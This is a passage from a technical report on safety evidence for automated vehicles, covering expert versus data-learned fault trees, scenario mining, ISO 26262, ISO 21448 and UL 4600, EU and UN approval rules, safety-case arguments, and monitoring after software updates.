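The estimate depends heavily on how much weight the expert's opinion gets. If it counts as 100 encounters, the same log gives 31/1,100, or 2.8%. If it counts as 10,000, the result is 130/11,000, or 1.2%. The expert teams in the earlier reliability exercise underestimated their own uncertainty, so engineers should probably give an expert less weight than the expert asks for. They should also investigate when the log contains three times as many misses as expected, because the expert may have been wrong or the new encounters may have happened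 at night.

For rare faults, the new data hardly change the expert's estimate. Suppose the expert puts the planner's failure probability at 1 in 10,000, and this estimate carries the weight of 10,000 encounters. If the 1,000 new encounters contain no planner failure, the updated estimate is 1 in 11,000, which is 9% lower. The method therefore corrects the expert where failures are common, but it still relies almost entirely on judgement for the rarest faults, where expert estimates are hardest to check.

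This kind of update also changes only the numbers, so it can't reveal a common cause, such as fog, that is missing from the tree.

### Measured and assumed weaknesses

People who compare expert and learned analyses often say that experts overlook interactions and misjudge frequencies, while learned models miss events that were not recorded or have not happened yet. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

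| Claim | Measured support |
|---|---|
| Experts misjudge frequencies | Partial. Six teams' estimates for the same accident differed by factors of 6 to 14,000 even with shared assumptions, but nobody compared them with real accident rates. |
| Experts overlook interactions between faults | None in these studies. |
| Learned trees miss combinations that have not occurred | Yes, on generated data, in the tests by Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar. |
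| Learned trees miss faults that nobody recorded | Certain in principle, but nobody has measured how often this happens with vehicle logs. |
| Language models misjudge controllability | Yes, measured against engineers' ratings, which may themselves be inconsistent. |

The claim about interactions is plausible. Khastgir and colleagues repeat it, writing that some older methods, developed for simpler systems, fall short for modern ones in which software, hardware and people affect each other in many ways. They cite earlier literature and didn't test the claim. In the ammonia exercise, the seven teams' lists of accidents differed substantially in detail, but all included the most important ones. That is mildly reassuring about single hazards, but it doesn't show how many combinations of faults the teams missed. To find out, someone would have to check whether the manufacturer's fault trees already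 contained the combinations that caused real failures.

Data help most with estimating frequencies. Even after allowing for search errors, the rate of cut-ins in the Dutch recordings was uncertain by only about 25% either way for the route and conditions in question, while expert teams' frequency estimates for one unloading arm could differ by a factor of hundreds. The comparison is somewhat biased in the data's favor, because cut-ins are much more common than accidents at ammonia plants.

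None of these studies gave the same vehicle to both experts and an algorithm. Researchers could do so with a simulated vehicle whose faults they had set. Several teams of engineers would receive the design documents, an algorithm would receive the driving logs, and a third group would work with both. The researchers could then count how many true cut sets each missed and how many false ones it added, and measure how far its estimated failure probability was from the true value. Using several teams would also show whether the algorithm differs more from the engineers than they do from each other.

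## What standards and regulators ask of learned safety evidence

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell an automated vehicle, whether people or algorithms produced the safety analysis. The EU's rules explicitly allow manufacturers to derive test scenarios from recorded data, but not to rely on those data alone. None of the main standards and regulations requires scenario mining, and none appears to have specific rules for fault trees learned from data. Developers who use one therefore have to justify it under the general requirements for safety analyses, software tools and safety cases.

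### Three voluntary standards

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard behind the ASIL ratings, highly recommends a deductive analysis for designs rated ASIL C or D. Deductive analyses, such as fault tree analysis, work backwards from a failure to its causes. At every ASIL, the standard also highly recommends an inductive analysis, which starts from a component fault and works out its consequences. Engineers could use a learned tree in the deductive analysis, because the standard doesn't prescribe how to build the tree. They must also examine dependent failures, in which one cause disables several parts or one failure triggers another, so a tree that treats the camera and lidar as independent doesn't meet this requirement.

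The standard's numerical targets apply only to random hardware failures, not to a camera that works as built but misses a pedestrian. At ASIL D, the target is fewer than 10 failures per billion hours. Engineers may take component failure rates from recognised handbooks, field or test statistics, or reasoned expert judgement, so logs could supply the rate for a loose camera connector.

ISO 26262 also covers the software tools that engineers use. Engineers first ask whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the vehicle or fail to detect one. If it could, they judge how likely they are to notice the malfunction or its effects, and assign the tool one of three confidence levels. A tool whose errors would almost certainly be noticed needs no qualification. If the errors would probably go unnoticed and the vehicle function is rated ASIL C or D, the standard recommends validating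 the tool or developing it to a safety standard over relying on a record of past use.

By this logic, a scenario search used to choose safety tests belongs at the strictest level unless someone checks it independently. If the search misses a dangerous cut-in, the test for it will be missing too, without any warning. A second search on the same tracks is a poor check, because the tracks omit any vehicle that the sensors missed. If a language model writes the search program, it may also write a different one next time. A developer could save each program, have an engineer review it, and validate that fixed version instead of the model.

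ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without a fault. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Scenario mining helps mainly with the known scenarios, by finding more examples and measuring how often they occur. The completeness statistics described earlier give some support for the claim about unknown scenarios, but only under assumptions that driving logs often violate.

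UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists many topics the safety case must address, including tools, maintenance and changes to the product, but it doesn't set a fixed series of road tests. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. Developers can use mined scenarios and learned fault trees as evidence if they can defend them.

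### Scenarios and reports under EU law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated driving systems. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March 2026, mainly by adding requirements for automated valet parking so that manufacturers can sell vehicles with this feature in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The amendment did not change the principles for deriving scenarios or the reporting duties.

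The 2022 regulation describes two ways to generate scenarios. In a knowledge-based approach, experts systematically identify hazardous events, and in a data-based approach, developers identify and classify scenarios that occur in the available data. Manufacturers can use either, but they must document the method and support their assumptions with evidence such as data collection campaigns or accident records. They must also cover the scenarios in a minimum set that are relevant to the operational design domain, even if their own logs contain none of them.

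For critical scenarios, the regulation states that parameter values shouldn't be limited to those already observed in databases. Its rule for cut-ins shows why this matters. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane, is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the maximum deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the limit is 0.71 seconds, or a gap of about 4 metres. If the closest cut-in logged at that closing speed had a gap of 6 metres, the manufacturer would still be responsible for gaps between 4 and 6 metres. The approval tests must also include cut-ins so close that no vehicle could avoid a collision.

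The safety analysis must work both from hazards down to the design and from the design up to hazards. Fault trees are optional, since the regulation lists fault tree analysis as one of several suitable methods. The authority must also check how the vehicle reacts to a fault in any individual unit, by feeding in signals that imitate the fault. In the pedestrian example, these tests would cover camera, lidar and planner faults separately, but not necessarily camera and lidar faults together, which is the combination that a learned tree is supposed to reveal.

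After approval, the manufacturer must report without delay any collision that causes an injury needing medical assistance, an airbag deployment or damage above a set threshold. It has a month to report certain other problems it needs to remedy, such as driving outside the operational design domain. Every year, it must also report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios, along with failures and other occurrences, as rates per hour or kilometre. The annual report must show that the vehicle's performance is consistent with the assessment made before it went on sale.

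The vehicle must record 17 kinds of occurrence, such as emergency manoeuvres, system failures and collisions. Each entry identifies the software version, which California's rule for system failures during testing does not require. A manufacturer that wants to learn a fault tree needs much fuller logs than the law requires, because the list does not include cases where one sensor missed a pedestrian that the other detected, or the many encounters in which nothing went wrong.

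### The UN regulation in 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved a similar framework on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It consists of a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, and a Global Technical Regulation for countries with other approval systems, such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26.

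The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) calls it a draft and gives the member countries of the underlying treaty six months to object. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027. The GTR has no direct legal force. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start a process to put some or all of it into national law, or to tell the forum why it can't.

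A Japanese official told the forum in March that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that regulators will audit the scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Mined scenarios and learned fault trees could therefore serve as evidence, but whether they are accepted will depend largely on individual authorities. The guidance on what evidence to provide was still a draft in mid-2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives September as the date for a revised version.

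### The developer's argument

Suppose a developer claims that its vehicle fails to brake in at most 5 of every 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and supports this with a learned tree that gives a figure of 3. The argument has four premises:

1. The logs represent the operational design domain.
2. The scenario search misses few relevant encounters.
3. The gates in the tree describe causes, not just events that occur together.
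4. The results still hold for the current software.

All four have to be true. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four hold is 66%. If the doubts are related, the chance could be from 60% to 90%.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the UK's defence laboratory, recommend recording doubts in the safety case as "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a failure that the fault tree rules out. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim, such as the discovery that the people who checked the search saw only its results. The developer has to answer each defeater with further claims and evidence, or weaken the original claim.

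### Logs and the operational design domain

To check the first premise, a reviewer could ask how many hours the fleet recorded in each condition the vehicle is meant to handle. The European Commission lists seven conditions that the system must recognise, including rain or snow, light, fog, lane markings and type of road. Even with three levels for each, there are 2,187 combinations, so 10,000 hours of driving would average less than five hours per combination. Most fleets would have far more than that on dry roads by day and none for many other combinations.

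The reviewer could also ask for a statistical comparison with independent data. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, provides a model for this, although it compares simulated collisions with real ones. It compares the weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions and type of collision in DeepScenario, a set of simulated scenarios, with those in California's reports of collisions involving automated vehicles. The proportions differed significantly, although individual simulated collisions were similar to real ones. A data set like this can therefore supply realistic tests but give wrong estimates of exposure.

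The usual objection to recorded driving data is that companies collect it where and when it suits them. Test drivers also take over in difficult moments, so the log doesn't show whether the vehicle would have braked. Leaving these encounters out removes the hardest cases, but counting every takeover as a failure includes many that were only precautions. A reviewer could ask for results calculated both ways, and for simulations of what the vehicle would have done if the driver hadn't taken over.

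### Evidence that the search misses little

Checking the search results doesn't support the second premise, because it measures only precision. The reviewer needs recall, measured separately for the most dangerous cases. To show with 95% confidence that a search finds at least 95% of close cut-ins, the developer could label 59 of them and show that the search found every one. If the search missed one, the developer would need 93 in total. If the closest 5% of cut-ins count as close, then at the Dutch rate of 4.71 cut-ins an hour, collecting 59 close ones would take about 250 hours of fully annotated driving.

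A reviewer can object that the annotators relied on the same tracks as the search, so a pedestrian whom no sensor detected is missing from both the labels and the search results, and the measured recall is too high. Better evidence comes from people who label the raw images without seeing the tracks, or from a separate source such as a roadside camera. The developer would also have to repeat the check after changing the search rules or the software that produces the tracks.

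### Evidence for causal gates

The third premise is the hardest to support from logs alone, because an unrecorded common cause such as fog can produce the same associations as a direct link. The reviewer could ask for design documents that show how one fault could lead to the next, a dependent failure analysis, and fault injection for every minimal cut set. For the pedestrian tree, fault injection means disabling the camera and lidar together and confirming that the vehicle doesn't brake, then restoring each in turn and confirming that it does.

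These tests can confirm the cut sets in the tree but don't show that the list is complete. To check completeness, testers also have to inject combinations that the tree classes as harmless. A tree with 29 basic events has 29 single faults and 406 pairs, which is manageable in a simulator. It also has 3,654 combinations of three, and the effect of each may change in rain or at another speed. The inductive analysis is a useful cross-check. If it identifies a single fault that stops the vehicle from braking and the learned tree doesn't list that fault as a one-event cut set, one of the two analyses is wrong.

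### What a software update changes

A software update can make the fourth premise false. Suppose the pedestrian vehicle brakes too often for shadows, so the developer changes the software to brake only when camera and lidar both detect a pedestrian. The sensors are the same, but a miss by either one now causes a failure. The tree changes from (camera AND lidar) OR planner to camera OR lidar OR planner. With the same fault probabilities as before, the vehicle fails to brake in 299 of 10,000 encounters instead of 3. A tree learned from the old logs would underestimate the new failure rate by a factor of about 100, even though the logs accurately described the vehicle before the update.

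The developer can keep using the traffic exposure estimates after the update, because they describe other people's behaviour, such as how often pedestrians step into the road, and depend much less on the vehicle's software. But some updates do affect them. If an update makes the vehicle leave a larger gap to the car ahead, more drivers may cut in. If it allows the vehicle onto motorways, the estimates no longer reflect the mix of roads it uses. A new perception system can also change the tracks, so that the search finds more cut-ins in the same traffic. To tell this apart from a real increase, the developer can run the old and new perception software on the same recordings.

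EU law provides part of what a reviewer needs to check this premise. The European Commission requires an identification number for the approved software, and manufacturers must follow UN rules on managing updates. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, update management systems are needed because an update may affect other approved functions in the vehicle. The reviewer could ask for the software version for every row of the learning data, and for an analysis of which fault-tree gates and probabilities each software change could affect.

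Relearning the tree from new driving is slow. A fleet that meets 2,000 pedestrians a day would need more than two weeks to reach the roughly 31,000 encounters required for a 95% chance of recording a planner failure. If the software were updated weekly, no version would collect enough data. Developers can save time by running stored sensor data through the new software. This works fairly well for detection, because the same images show the same pedestrians. It works less well for planning, because the recorded road users can't react if the new software brakes earlier or takes a different path.

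A small code change can have large effects, especially after engineers retrain a neural network. A claim that an update "only affects perception" is therefore weak unless the developer has also repeated the tests for the other parts of the fault tree.

### Detecting an expired model

Monitoring in service can reveal that a model no longer fits, but how quickly depends on what the developer measures. The most direct measure is the failure count. If the fault tree is right, 10,000 encounters should contain about 3 failures. An alarm set at 9 failures would then go off by chance in only 0.4% of batches of that size. If the true rate is 11.5 per 10,000, as in the fog example, the alarm has an 81% chance of going off in the first batch. If the rate has only doubled to 6, the chance is 15%, and detection takes 65,000 encounters on average.

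Individual sensor misses give an earlier warning because they are much more common than joint misses. In 10,000 encounters, the lidar should detect about 98 pedestrians that the camera misses. If an update doubles the camera's miss rate, this number rises to about 196, far more than chance would explain. Comparing the two sensors doesn't reveal pedestrians that both miss, though, so fog could make joint failures more common while the monitored figures look almost normal. Finding those cases takes test drivers' reports, public complaints, or human review of a random sample of raw images.

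A single correctly recorded failure that the tree rules out also shows that the tree is wrong. For mined scenarios, the equivalent warning is a rising share of driving that matches no category, or a cut-in rate well outside its earlier margin of error. The French transport ministry's methodological document *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (DGITM, 2024) stresses this use of driving experience as a source of new scenarios.

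Legal reporting deadlines are too slow for this purpose. An annual report of average rates could cover a dozen software versions, and one bad version might hardly change the average. Developers need to monitor each version separately and decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, such as by withdrawing the update or keeping the vehicles off certain roads. EU law requires manufacturers to have processes for dealing with safety gaps after sale, but it sets no statistical thresholds for when a fault tree or an exposure estimate is out of date.
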